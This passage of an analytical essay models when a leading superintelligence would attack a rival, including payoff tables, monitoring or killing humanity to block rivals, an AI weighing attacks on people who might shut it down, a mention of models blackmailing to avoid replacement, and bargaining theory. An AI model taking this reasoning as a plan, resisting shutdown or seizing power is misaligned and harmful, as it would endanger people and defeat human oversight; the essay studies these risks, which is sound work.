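The average margin is two-thirds of a standard deviation above zero, so Leader has about a 75% chance of success. If the expected lag is 60 days instead of 120, the average margin is −30 days and the chance falls to about 25%.

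| Expected lag | Average margin | Leader's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | −60 days | 9% |
| 60 days | −30 days | 25% |
| 90 days | 0 days | 50% |
| 120 days | 30 days | 75% |
| 180 days | 90 days | 98% |

With a few months' difference in the lag, Leader goes from almost certain to fail to almost certain to succeed. Today's AI companies are between one and several months apart, so the gaps between them cover most of the range of lags in this table.

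### What Leader stands to gain or lose

An attack with a good chance of success may still not be worthwhile. In the next version of their model, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop the assumption that systems act automatically and let each one choose the option with the highest expected value.

Let victory be worth 1 to Leader, not attacking 0.7 and a failed attack 0.2. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected value of attacking is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.2. Leader attacks if this is more than 0.7:

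*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) > 0.7

0.8*p* > 0.5

*p* > 0.625

In general, the threshold is the value of not attacking minus the value of failure, divided by the value of victory minus the value of failure. Here that is (0.7 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.625. With an expected lag of 120 days, Leader has a 75% chance of victory, which is above the threshold, so it attacks. With a lag of 60 days, its chance is 25% and it doesn't. Leader's decision changes at a lag of about 104 days.

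The threshold is very sensitive to the payoffs. Victory is worth 1 in every row of this table.

| Value of not attacking | Value of a failed attack | Threshold | Lag of 120 days | Lag of 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 62.5% | Attack | Don't attack |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0% | Attack | Attack |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | About 94% | Don't attack | Don't attack |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 12.5% | Attack | Attack |

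If Leader loses nothing by failing, any chance of success is enough to justify an attack. If peace is worth 0.95, Leader needs to be about 94% sure of success. With these attack and defence times, that would require an expected lag of about 159 days.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein believe the true payoffs resemble the last row. They think victory is worth far more to Leader than either other outcome, because Laggard would otherwise keep interfering with Leader's plans and might one day overtake and attack it. A failed attack is somewhat worse than not attacking, since Leader would have wasted resources and might suffer retaliation or lose the chance to trade with Laggard. They conclude that a leading system will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

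That ranking fits a Leader that wants to prove ever more theorems much better than one that wants only clean water for a city, because the second Leader might get 95% of what it wants without a fight. The model assumes the payoffs, so it can't show which kind of Leader to expect.

A failed attack may also hurt Leader more than the draft suggests. Laggard belongs to a company in another country, and that country's government might see the attack as an act of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that states might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. At month 12, Leader would probably still depend on power stations and chip factories in its own country, so it would have a lot to lose from a war.

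Laggard's choice is simpler because it loses little by trying to defend itself. Being attacked after a failed defence is about as bad as being attacked with no defence. Suppose Laggard thinks there is a 50% chance that Leader will attack, and that a defence would be ready in time in a quarter of those cases. Defending then raises its chance of survival from 50% to 62.5%, which justifies using a good deal of computing power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect Laggard to defend itself even if it thinks it will probably be too late.

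### Could Leader defend itself instead?

Once the roles are no longer fixed, Leader can choose to defend and Laggard can choose to attack. Laggard can't finish an attack before *L* + *T* + *A*, and Leader can finish its defence at *T* + *D*. Laggard's attack succeeds if

*L* + *A* < *D*

In the running example, if Leader spent its lead on building defences, Laggard could disable it at month 20, one month before the defences were ready. So Leader can't make itself safe by defending, which gives it a strong reason to attack even if it doesn't want more chips.

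In the closer contest, however, Laggard would need 270 days on average and Leader's defence takes only 60, so Leader would almost certainly finish in time. But Leader's attack has a one-in-four chance of failing even with the longer lag.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless expect a leading system to attack, because they rate a failed attack roughly as high as a successful defence. In both cases the two systems survive as adversaries. But this ranking depends on there being only one round. After a failed attack, Leader would face a hostile, defended Laggard without having built any defences of its own. If Laggard could strike back, a successful defence would be much better than a failed attack. Leader would then have to compare attacking with being safely defended, as well as with doing nothing.

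The draft's reasoning about Laggard is more convincing. If Laggard spends its time preparing an attack, Leader may strike first and find it undefended. This is the worst outcome for Laggard, so it will usually prefer to defend.

### Not knowing who is first

So far we have assumed that Leader knows it is first. It might not, because the leading companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a while. A system that had finished its takeoff could find out which models were on sale, but it might not be able to find out what was running in a secret government laboratory.

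Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let the lag be negative to represent the possibility that the system is behind its rival. A system that is sure of a six-month gap but has no idea who is ahead gives even odds to lags of six months and minus six months. In the closer contest, where the gap is 120 days, a system that is ahead has an average margin of 30 days and a 75% chance of success, while one that is behind has an average margin of −210 days and almost no chance. If the system gives even odds to being ahead or behind, its overall chance is about 37%, well below the threshold of 62.5%. With the same payoffs, it would need to be about 84% sure that it is ahead for an attack to be worthwhile.

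Uncertainty about who is first also makes defence more attractive. A system that may be second has to allow for an attack already under way, which would destroy it if it had prepared nothing. The draft concludes that this uncertainty makes every system less likely to attack.

This result doesn't hold if attacks are quick enough. In the running example, an aggressive first system would disable the second at month 14, four months before the second finished its takeoff. A system that has finished its takeoff and is still running can therefore infer that it is either first or behind a system that chose not to attack. Its own attack would succeed in both cases. If it is first, it has the advantages already described. If it is second, it can attack by month 20, and any defences the first system began building at month 12 won't be ready until month 21. With these numbers, a system gains little from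 knowing its position, because it would attack either way. It would have to be more careful if the other system might only have delayed its attack, but the model rules this out by assuming a single round.

### More than one rival

If there are several rivals, Leader has to defeat all of them to end up without a rival. If it has a 75% chance against each and the results are independent, its chance of beating two is 56%, which is below the threshold, and its chance of beating five is 24%. It would also have to divide its resources, which would make each attack slower.

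Independence is a strong assumption, however. If all the rivals run on similar chips and software, one flaw may let Leader into every one of them, and its chance of defeating five could be nearly as high as its chance of defeating one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly say that systems with different weaknesses are harder to defeat together.

The rivals are also unlikely to be equally far behind. Suppose Laggard is 120 days behind Leader and a third system is 200 days behind. Leader's chance of success against the third system alone is over 99%, so its chance against both is about 74%, hardly less than against Laggard alone. The difficulty therefore depends mostly on how many rivals are close behind.

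More rivals also mean more possible attackers. The draft assumes that a completed defence protects a system from all of them, so each additional rival makes defence more valuable. Other systems may have reason to join forces against whichever one seems about to win, as players often do in a board game. An attack on Laggard could turn every other system against Leader, which would make a failed attack worse for Leader.

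### When waiting makes the odds worse

In another model of the same choice, a system with many rivals should do nearly the opposite. The systems in this model are too weak to take over the world when they first appear and have to build up strength over years. Each wants everything for itself, so it must eventually defeat humanity and then every other AI.

Waiting makes such a system's plan for defeating humanity more likely to work, but new AIs keep appearing in the meantime. If *P* is the chance of defeating humanity and *N* is the number of AIs in the final war, each equally likely to win it, then the system's overall chance of success is *P*/*N*. *N* can be adjusted up or down if the AIs' chances are unequal, since earlier systems might benefit from their head start, or later ones from having fewer design faults.

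Whether to wait depends on which of the two grows faster. Both systems in the following table start alone, each with a 1% chance of defeating humanity.

| Years waited | *P* doubles every year and *N* grows by half | *P* grows by half every year and *N* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 6.6 | 6.8% | 0.15% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.10% |

The fast-growing system does best to wait until *P*, its chance of defeating humanity, reaches 100% after about 6.6 years, and then attack. Waiting longer lowers its overall chance of success because *P* can't rise any further and rivals keep arriving. The slow-growing system does best to attack immediately, even though it has only a 1% chance of success. That would also be true if it had started with a 10% or 0.001% chance, because the best time to attack depends only on the growth rates.

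The weakest systems therefore have the most reason to attack early. Even a strong system may prefer a quick, risky plan to a slow, safe one. A plan whose chance of success against humanity rose to 50% in three years and never went higher would give the fast-growing system a 15% chance overall, more than twice its best result in the table.

The same reasoning applies to a system's own successors. If a system knows that its developer will replace it next month with a version that has different goals, it has almost nothing to gain by waiting. The models in Anthropic's blackmail experiments were in roughly this position.

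If this model were right, people would probably see many failed attacks before a successful one. That would make a long, quiet build-up to a takeover less likely and give governments time to respond, but an early failure could still kill thousands of people.

### Why the two models disagree

Most of the disagreement between the two models comes from the value of peace. In the early-attack model, a system ends up with nothing if its attack fails, and also if it never attacks, because some other AI eventually destroys it. Setting both values to 0 in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formula gives a threshold of (0 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0, so even a 1% chance of success justifies attacking. If peace were worth even 0.05, the threshold would be 5%, and a system with a 1% chance would hold back. Both models therefore imply that a system with nothing to lose should attack, but they differ on how often a system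 is in that position.

Adding rivals has opposite effects in the two models because they make different assumptions about defence. In *The Polarity Problem*, a single completed defence permanently protects a system from every rival, so a system with many rivals should build one. In the early-attack model, no defence lasts, so each new rival is a reason to attack sooner. Which assumption is closer to the truth may depend on whether mature superintelligences can find and repair practically all the flaws in their own computers.

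The models also assume different levels of strength. *The Polarity Problem* covers systems that have finished their takeoff and can carry out an attack that is sure to work if it comes in time. It fits Leader at month 12 much better than the early-attack model does. The early-attack model covers systems that would still probably lose, and it fits Laggard, the weaker AIs that come before Leader and Laggard, and old versions that are about to be replaced.

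### When would Leader attack?

Neither model requires Leader to attack the moment it can. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, worked out when an AI should attack the people who might shut it down. The AI receives a reward of 1 at every step while it runs, and at each step there is a chance *p* that people turn it off for good. It can end that danger by paying a one-time cost. The discount factor *γ* is the value it places on a reward at the next step compared with the same reward now. Attacking is worthwhile if the cost is below

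*γ*/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

For an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, this comes to 99 − 50.25, so the AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove the risk. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown per step would give up fewer than four. Patience matters more than danger here, since the less patient AI would give up much less despite facing ten times the risk.

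In this model an attack always succeeds and the AI always loses the same amount by attacking, so it should attack either immediately or never. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made success more likely or reduced that loss. Leader is in that situation. Laggard can't harm it before month 20, and Leader's attack takes two months, so Leader can start at any time from month 12 until just before month 18. It could use those months to gather information, test its methods and become less dependent on people. Waiting would do it no harm as long as its estimate of the lag was right. If Laggard might be two months closer than it appears, Leader would have to start by month 16.

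Fear of what the other side will do may shorten this wait. Saklakov also considers a game in which people know what the AI stands to gain. If the AI would lose nothing by attacking, their best move is to shut it down first, and no stable peace is possible. The developers of Leader and Laggard could both reason this way about Leader.

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a ruinous war may not restrain either side. Tan models two players racing to deploy powerful AI, where the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would ruin both. Each player suffers the disaster whichever of them causes it, so the loss counts equally against acting and waiting and cancels out, much as takeoff time does in *The Polarity Problem*. Making the disaster worse therefore doesn't make either player wait.

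The cancellation requires that holding back does nothing to prevent the disaster. That is reasonable for a race in which the opponent will go ahead anyway, but less so for Leader, because the war its attack would start might never happen otherwise. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also models a race, between the United States and China. In the simplest version, each side does best to sabotage the other, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike adds instability. But Root finds that large shared risks could create the conditions for cooperation. Tan attributes a similar difference with another study to timing, because players who haven't started to race can still choose restraint, while those already racing assume the other won't.

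Laggard may be the one that assumes this. At month 12 it is only halfway through its takeoff, and it knows that Leader could disable it by month 14. If it thinks Leader will do so, it loses nothing by attempting sabotage first, however poor its chances. Leader can foresee this, which gives it a reason to attack at month 12 instead of waiting, and Laggard can foresee that too. Two systems that would both have preferred to wait could end up fighting as early as possible.

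## Which way of stopping rivals would cost least?

Disabling Laggard would not stop its developer or other AI companies from trying again, so Leader would also want to prevent later attempts. It could act on the people who build such systems, their chips, their knowledge, or each new rival as it appeared.

Any measure uses resources, may fail, and may reveal what Leader is doing. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, point out that if a team learns that a competitor's AI has begun to improve itself, it may rush to start its own system, even if it isn't ready. A clumsy attempt at prevention could therefore make the next superintelligence arrive sooner.

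### Six kinds of measure

The table gives rough judgements for Leader at month 12, when it can first act on a world scale.

| Measure | Acts on | Cost to Leader | How it could fail | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading governments to ban further work | People | Very low | Some countries refuse or cheat | Low, if people make the case |
| Controlling the chip supply | Chips | Moderate | Chips already sold keep working | Buyers notice a shortage |
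| Monitoring | People, chips and knowledge | Moderate, and it never ends | One missed project may be enough | High, if the monitoring is thorough |
| Taking over the projects | People, chips and knowledge | Moderate, but Leader gains computing power | New projects start elsewhere | Low, if staff carry on as before |
| Disabling each rival | The finished system | Two months' work in Laggard's case | It has to succeed every time | High, with a risk of war |
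| Killing or disempowering humanity | People | Very high, while Leader needs their work | A rival that is already running may carry on | Total |

Leader could start arguing for a ban before month 12, because a campaign doesn't require world-scale power. Leader would find allies among people who fear AI, such as Soares, who called for a worldwide freeze in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025). But a government alarmed enough to ban a second superintelligence would probably want to shut down the first as well. Leader would need a ban that exempted it, which Laggard's government would have little reason to sign.

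Chips are easier to control than people because so few companies can make the best ones. The research group AI Impacts describes the supply chain for these chips as one of the most complicated ever created, with only a few key players at each step. But it also says an AI chip works for about five to seven years. If Leader cut off the supply at month 12, Laggard's chips would still be working long after month 18, when Laggard could act on a world scale. Chip control would work much better against projects that hadn't yet bought their hardware.

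Monitoring would be easy at first if building a superintelligence required a huge data centre, but better methods would reduce the number of chips needed. If that number halved every year, a project that took 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, and Leader would have to watch far more buildings. Leader's own powers would presumably be growing too, so monitoring might not get harder for it.

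Knowledge is the hardest of the four to remove, because it exists in published papers, private files and the memories of thousands of people. Leader could slow the spread by helping its developer keep secrets, which the developer would want anyway.

Taking over a rival project would remove a competitor and also give Leader the project's computers. Leader could do this openly, if its developer bought the other company, or secretly, if it came to control the software that the other company's staff relied on. It might begin with its own developer because, as Turchin and Denkenberger point out, a system's creators might start a second copy with different goals.

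Disabling each rival as it appeared would be a poor long-term plan. Suppose six projects together produced three new superintelligences a year, as in the simplest case earlier, and Leader had a 95% chance of beating each. Its chance of beating all of them would be 86% after one year but only 46% after five. Turchin and Denkenberger consider a more extreme case, in which a thousand teams succeed at random times within one year. The typical gap between the first two successes would be about eight hours. They add that most existing teams work on narrower kinds of AI. But if there were anywhere near a thousand rival teams, Leader would do better to control something they all needed than to deal with them one by one.

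Killing people would do little to stop Laggard. By month 12 Laggard is halfway through its takeoff and may no longer need its engineers to improve. It would still need electricity, but so would Leader, which would have good reason not to disrupt its own power supply during the contest. Killing people would mainly prevent later rivals, so Leader would have no need to do it before month 18.

### Soares's step from prevention to killing

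Soares wrote in a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing people sounds much easier than monitoring them, because they would keep trying to defeat the monitoring. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asked. Extinction is the only measure in the table that would permanently end human attempts to build rivals, because every other measure leaves people alive who might eventually get around it.

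In another footnote, Soares says he thinks a capable enough AI will stop trading with people once it can turn their atoms into something more useful to it than they are, but that it might kill them sooner to keep them from creating other AIs. He thinks people would die even without the threat of a rival, but that threat gives the first system a reason to act while people are still useful.

Soares has since put more weight on the other reasons. When Bateman asked why a superintelligence would want to kill everyone, Soares replied that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so the AI would compete with people for them. He compared this to builders destroying ants' homes without hating ants. He gave much the same answer in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), where he described human deaths as a side effect of an AI building its own infrastructure.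 MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025) keeps the argument about rivals as one reason among several.

Christiano disputed the comparison in the discussion below Soares's post. He thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could let humanity live using much less than a trillionth of its resources, with much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Killing everyone would save so little, he argued, that an AI with even a slight wish for people to survive would let them live, and one with a slight wish for them to die would kill them. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on wildlife, fictional characters and gods they don't believe in.

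Another participant thought the monitoring might involve several superintelligent AI guards for each person, which could also run the local machinery and look after the person's home. The participant thought these guards would use little energy compared with people's own bodies, and that an AI society would already have equally secure machines everywhere else. If so, guarding people would need no new technology.

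Both claims are about a system that already has enormous resources. A human body uses about 100 watts. If each person's guards needed ten times as much, or 1,000 watts, guarding eight billion people would take eight trillion watts. That is about a fiftieth of a trillionth of the Sun's output, a negligible share for a system that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. But it is more than twice what all the world's power stations produce today. Leader could not supply nearly that much power at month 12, even if its guards were that efficient, and today's AI is far less efficient than a brain.

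However, Leader wouldn't need to watch all of humanity, which is the option Soares compares with killing all of humanity. In the early years, it would need to guard only the small group of people with the skills to build a superintelligence and the few places with enough chips. If that group numbered 100,000, guarding them would take 100 million watts, which a single large data centre already uses. The group would grow as knowledge spread and the work became easier, but Leader's resources would grow too.

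Guarding people would also account for only a small part of the resources a superintelligence would give up by leaving them alive. Building factories as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates a similar delay, which would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually control. That fraction is still tiny, but it is up to a thousand times Christiano's trillionth.

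### Why an early system can't afford to kill everyone

People would pose the greatest threat to a system that had only just surpassed them. Christiano agreed that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, since it might have no other way to ensure they weren't a threat. He and Soares are fairly close on the threat people would pose to such a system, but their dispute also covers other questions.

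But a weak AI also needs people. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself. Its computers would depend on an electricity grid whose parts break, and people make and fit the replacements. Much of the knowledge needed to make chips has never been written down. Engineers learn it on the job, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. Even an AI with good robot hands would have to learn these skills.

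The AI could practise first, but AI Impacts thinks people would detect that more easily than a hidden motive. A company would probably notice its AI building a chip factory, even if it didn't know whether the AI was lying about its goals. The AI could also persuade or force the necessary workers to help, but they are spread across many countries and companies, so this would be harder than winning over one small group.

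One reader of the essay objected that it didn't try to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so missed obvious ways to make it easier. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long. Part of the answer depends on how long chips last. If Leader could keep the electricity on, it might have several years to learn to make new chips before the old ones wore out. It could also stockpile spare parts while people were still making them. The grid would be the more urgent problem, because a data centre without power stops at once.

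According to The Spectator, Soares and Yudkowsky write in their book that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first. They don't expect this to last. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the book's website, notes that a human and a chess program together play better than a human alone but worse than the program alone. People may end up hindering work in power stations and laboratories in the same way.

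An AI that didn't care about its own future might kill everyone anyway. AI Impacts accepts this but argues that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek control. Such an AI would also have less reason to worry about a second superintelligence.

We can compare killing with monitoring using invented risks. Suppose that killing everyone at month 12 would give Leader a 30% chance of losing its power or chips before it could replace the workers, but that after five years its robots could do all the work and this risk would be gone. If monitoring had a 1% chance each year of letting a rival through, waiting five years would carry a risk of about 5%. The yearly chance would have to be about 7% for the two risks to be equal, so Leader should wait unless monitoring is very unreliable.

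After five years, Leader could kill people without endangering itself, but by then it might also be able to guard them using almost no resources. Soares's step from preventing rivals to killing people is most plausible for the period when Leader no longer needs people but can't yet contain them easily. This period may be short, because a system whose robots can run every mine, power station and chip factory could probably build guards as well.

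It could also be the most violent period. People would see robots taking over the last jobs that gave them any power over Leader, and some might attack while they still had a chance. Leader could foresee this and attack first.

The leader's need for workers wouldn't protect everyone, even in the early years. The leader needs the people who keep the grid and the chip industry going, and those who feed and supply them, but it may not need the rest. AI Impacts argues only that killing everybody would be suicidal. Redwood Research thinks an AI might kill a large part of humanity to make a takeover more likely to succeed, or because it lacked total control and people still posed a slight threat. Redwood also thinks that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies during a transition.

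### Would slight concern be enough?

Christiano's argument requires the first system to care about people at least a little. Soares had already written in the post that making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another article on the book's website, explains why he and Yudkowsky think so. An AI might have many human-like preferences, but they would interact with one another. People say they want to preserve nature, for example, but many would remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they had the technology. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to change it first.

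On Clearer Thinking, Soares compared this to how people bred dogs from wolves, because they cared about wolves a little but cared more about something slightly different. He told Christiano that an AI was moderately likely to care about something rather like humans, but he counts replacing people with an improved imitation as killing them. So he and Christiano disagree more about what an AI would do with such a concern than about whether it would have one.

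Redwood Research estimates about an 85% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because someone else would reward it. It estimates about a 70% chance that this motivation exists and is enough to save people from industrial expansion. A reader who accepted the general reasoning put the chance of even a little concern at no more than 10 to 15%. Nobody can check these estimates by observing a superintelligence, and current models are weak evidence about one that could reshape the world.

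Redwood Research also separates two dangers that seem alike if we consider only Christiano's trillionth. A slight concern for people may stop an AI from killing them as a by-product of its factories, because sparing them would take so few of its resources. But it is unlikely to stop an AI from killing people to gain or keep power, which includes killing them to prevent a rival, because the AI might lose everything by sparing them. If Leader thought there was a 1% chance that people would build something able to destroy it, being willing to give up a billionth of its resources for them would not be enough to make it spare them.

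The essay very roughly estimates that if a misaligned AI takes over, industrial expansion would kill about 30% of people on average and have a 15% chance of causing extinction. If people survive that, killings connected with the takeover would claim about 25% on average and have a 5% chance of causing extinction. These killings could happen for many reasons besides preventing a rival, including failed attempts to take power. If these estimates are right, fear of a second superintelligence adds fairly little to the risk of extinction, though it could still contribute to a very large number of deaths.

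A non-lethal way of stopping rivals could still be terrible. If guards followed everyone and Leader controlled every chip factory, people might live comfortably but would have permanently lost control of their future. Disempowering humanity in this sense would prevent people from building rivals about as well as extinction would.

### Rivals as a reason to arm

Christiano thought that war between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason people would die after an AI takeover. Growing a few days faster makes almost no difference to an AI society as a whole, but it can decide a war. Two systems in a close contest might therefore take land, energy and materials that people need, even if both would prefer to spare people. Soares didn't expect such wars to last long, because he thought it would be easier for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage than Christiano believed.

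Soares fears that the first system will kill people because they might build a rival, while Christiano fears what will happen once a rival exists. On Christiano's view, people may therefore be safer if Leader disables Laggard early than if both are fully active after month 18. If Leader could quietly take over Laggard's project at month 12 without killing anyone, people would avoid both dangers.

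Turchin and Denkenberger argue that the need to face rivals pushes any AI with large enough goals towards military power. This includes a benevolent AI, because it can't protect people from other AIs unless it can reach everyone and defeat whatever threatens them. The possible opponents they list are the AI's creators, nation states, other teams building AI, and other AIs. They think stopping the other teams will probably be more urgent than disarming states, because another AI would be much harder to fight than the team building it.

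They compare this to political and religious movements that began with good intentions. The Soviet Union set out to improve workers' lives, came to believe that it had to spread its system abroad, and spent much of its wealth on the Cold War, which put the whole world at risk. The comparison shows that an army built to protect an ideal can do more harm than the ideal does good. It is weaker evidence that such harm is inevitable, because the Soviet Union faced an armed opponent for decades, while Leader might deal with Laggard in two months.

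The argument also depends on a broad definition of militarization. Turchin and Denkenberger mention an earlier view that an AI is unlikely to build its own military infrastructure because doing so would make it highly visible. They respond by defining militarization as any means of killing an opponent or changing its will without negotiation, together with a strategy for winning. Under this definition, secretly taking over Laggard's project is a military act even if nobody is hurt. So a benevolent Leader could hardly act against Laggard without militarizing, but it wouldn't necessarily need weapons that could kill millions of people.

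Whether it built such weapons would depend largely on how far ahead it was. Turchin and Denkenberger note that most writers assume the first superintelligence will be so much stronger than its opponents that it can defeat them with almost no harm. They think a smaller gap could mean a more violent conflict. They also warn that an AI may arm itself before it can predict the results well, so even a well-meaning one might start a war it didn't intend.

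They expect military projects that cooperate with people to have an early advantage over civilian ones and over AIs that work alone. This fits Leader's position at month 12, when its government might already see Laggard as a threat and could supply workers, factories and legal authority that Leader would need years to replace on its own. But Laggard's government could do the same for Laggard.

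## Would a deal serve it better?

Leader and Laggard would both lose time, chips and factories in a war. If they could foresee roughly how it would end, they could divide everything according to that outcome and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. *The Polarity Problem* excludes such bargains by assumption.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this waste the central puzzle about war. He imagines two players who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Otherwise, they can fight at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each player on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

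Fearon argues that a split of this kind nearly always exists because war always costs something. Rational opponents who fight anyway must have run into one of two obstacles. They may have private information that they gain by misrepresenting, or they may face a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself. Fearon also considers disputes over things that nobody can divide, but he finds this explanation weaker because the parties can add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem too, because the loser of a draw can still choose to fight.

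### What Leader and Laggard could agree on

Suppose that everything the two systems could have at peace is worth 1 in total. A successful attack gives all of it to Leader and leaves Laggard with 0. A failed attack leaves Leader with 0.2 and Laggard with 0.5, and destroys the remaining 0.3. In the closer contest, with an expected lag of 120 days, Leader's attack has a 75% chance of success. An attack is then worth

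0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80 to Leader

0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 to Laggard

Leader should accept any share above 0.80, and Laggard can concede up to 0.875, so both would do better with a split of 0.84 for Leader and 0.16 for Laggard than by fighting. Leader would get only 0.7 if it left Laggard alone, so a deal requires Laggard to give up at least 0.1 of the share it would keep in that case. Laggard has good reason to give this up, because Leader will attack if there is no deal.

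The room for a deal is the difference between what Laggard can concede and what Leader demands. With these payoffs it equals 0.3 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is Leader's chance of success.

| Leader's chance of success | Least Leader would accept | Most Laggard would concede | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.075 |
| 98% | 0.984 | 0.99 | 0.006 |

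When Leader is almost sure to win, it would gain almost nothing from a deal. Goldstein (2025) similarly argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that bargaining models don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the losses from a conflict shrink as one side becomes overwhelmingly stronger. With the running example's original timing, Leader would win easily, so Laggard could hope for very little from a deal.

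But these payoffs assume that a successful attack destroys nothing. If winning destroyed a tenth of the total in chips and power stations, even a Leader that was certain to win would settle for anything above 0.9. Laggard could improve its position by making sure that defeating it would destroy more.

### Disagreement about the odds

Leader and Laggard may disagree about who would win. If Laggard puts Leader's chance at 50%, it will concede at most 0.75, which is less than the 0.80 Leader demands. With these payoffs, a deal is possible only if Laggard thinks Leader's chance is above 60%.

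They could try to settle the matter by exchanging evidence. Fearon argues that rational opponents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement means at least one of them knows something it can't or won't share. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained in full how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

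Laggard would have the same difficulty. It could show how strong its defences were by listing every flaw it had repaired in its own software, but Leader could then look for flaws that weren't on the list.

The two systems might instead let a neutral program examine both of them and announce only the odds, or they might fight a simulated war and accept the result. This would avoid the waste, but the simulation would be accurate only if both sides revealed their secrets, and a system that expected to do badly would have reason to refuse or lie. Enforceable contracts don't fully solve this problem either. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, find that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the two sides have different information about the balance of power.

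### Why a growing rival has trouble buying peace

Even if Leader and Laggard agree on the odds, the odds will change. Suppose that waiting cuts Leader's chance of success from 75% to 40%. Laggard would then expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 from a war, so it would concede at most 0.70.

Laggard could promise Leader a share of 0.84 today. Once Laggard had grown stronger, it would gain by breaking the promise and offering 0.70 or less. Leader would have to accept 0.70, because a war would by then be worth only 0.52 to it. Leader can foresee this. Attacking now is worth 0.80 and waiting is worth at most 0.70, so Leader attacks unless Laggard can bind itself to its promise.

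Fearon argues that a declining state may start a preventive war to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia was becoming stronger, and a stronger Russia couldn't have credibly promised to stay out of the Balkans. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made them much more willing to risk war.

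Laggard might compensate Leader in advance by giving it everything until the balance shifts. If a share *w* of Leader's total interests concerns this early period, Leader would get *w* + 0.7 × (1 − *w*), which is more than 0.80 only if *w* is above a third. This offer might be enough for a Leader whose goal concerned the next two years. But if Leader wants to prove theorems for billions of years, the first few months count for almost nothing, so nothing Laggard could offer for that period would be enough.

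Laggard might also limit its own growth, by handing over chips or pausing its training. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, since this may save it from an attack. With the payoffs above, Laggard would have to keep Leader's chance of success at 60% or more, because below that it would no longer be willing to concede 0.80 later.

But chips would also make Leader stronger. If the transfer raised Leader's chance of success to 90%, Leader would want at least 0.92. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when Stalin demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Fearon finds that this problem arises only if even the smallest possible transfer changes the balance abruptly. Leader and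 Laggard could transfer chips a few at a time, but they couldn't transfer a decisive secret gradually.

A large advantage for whoever strikes first can also prevent a deal. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two equally strong systems can each win 65% of the time by striking first, and each loses the equivalent of 10% of what's at stake by going to war. Each then needs more than 55% of the stakes to hold back, and they can't both have that. If striking first raised the chance of winning only to 55%, each would need more than 45%, and an even split would keep the peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because a system that loses the first fight may not exist to punish anyone in the next round.

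Fearon thinks a first-strike advantage seldom rules out every bargain between states. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. This argument is weaker for Leader, which would have no such record with another superintelligence.

### Could AI systems bind themselves?

States have no higher authority to enforce their promises, and they can't directly observe one another's intentions. AI systems might have better ways to make promises credible. In a June 2026 post, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that a system could commit itself by changing its own values through further training, or by leaving later decisions to a successor trained to follow particular principles. It could let the other side check the commitment with interpretability tools, methods for working out what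 a neural network is doing.

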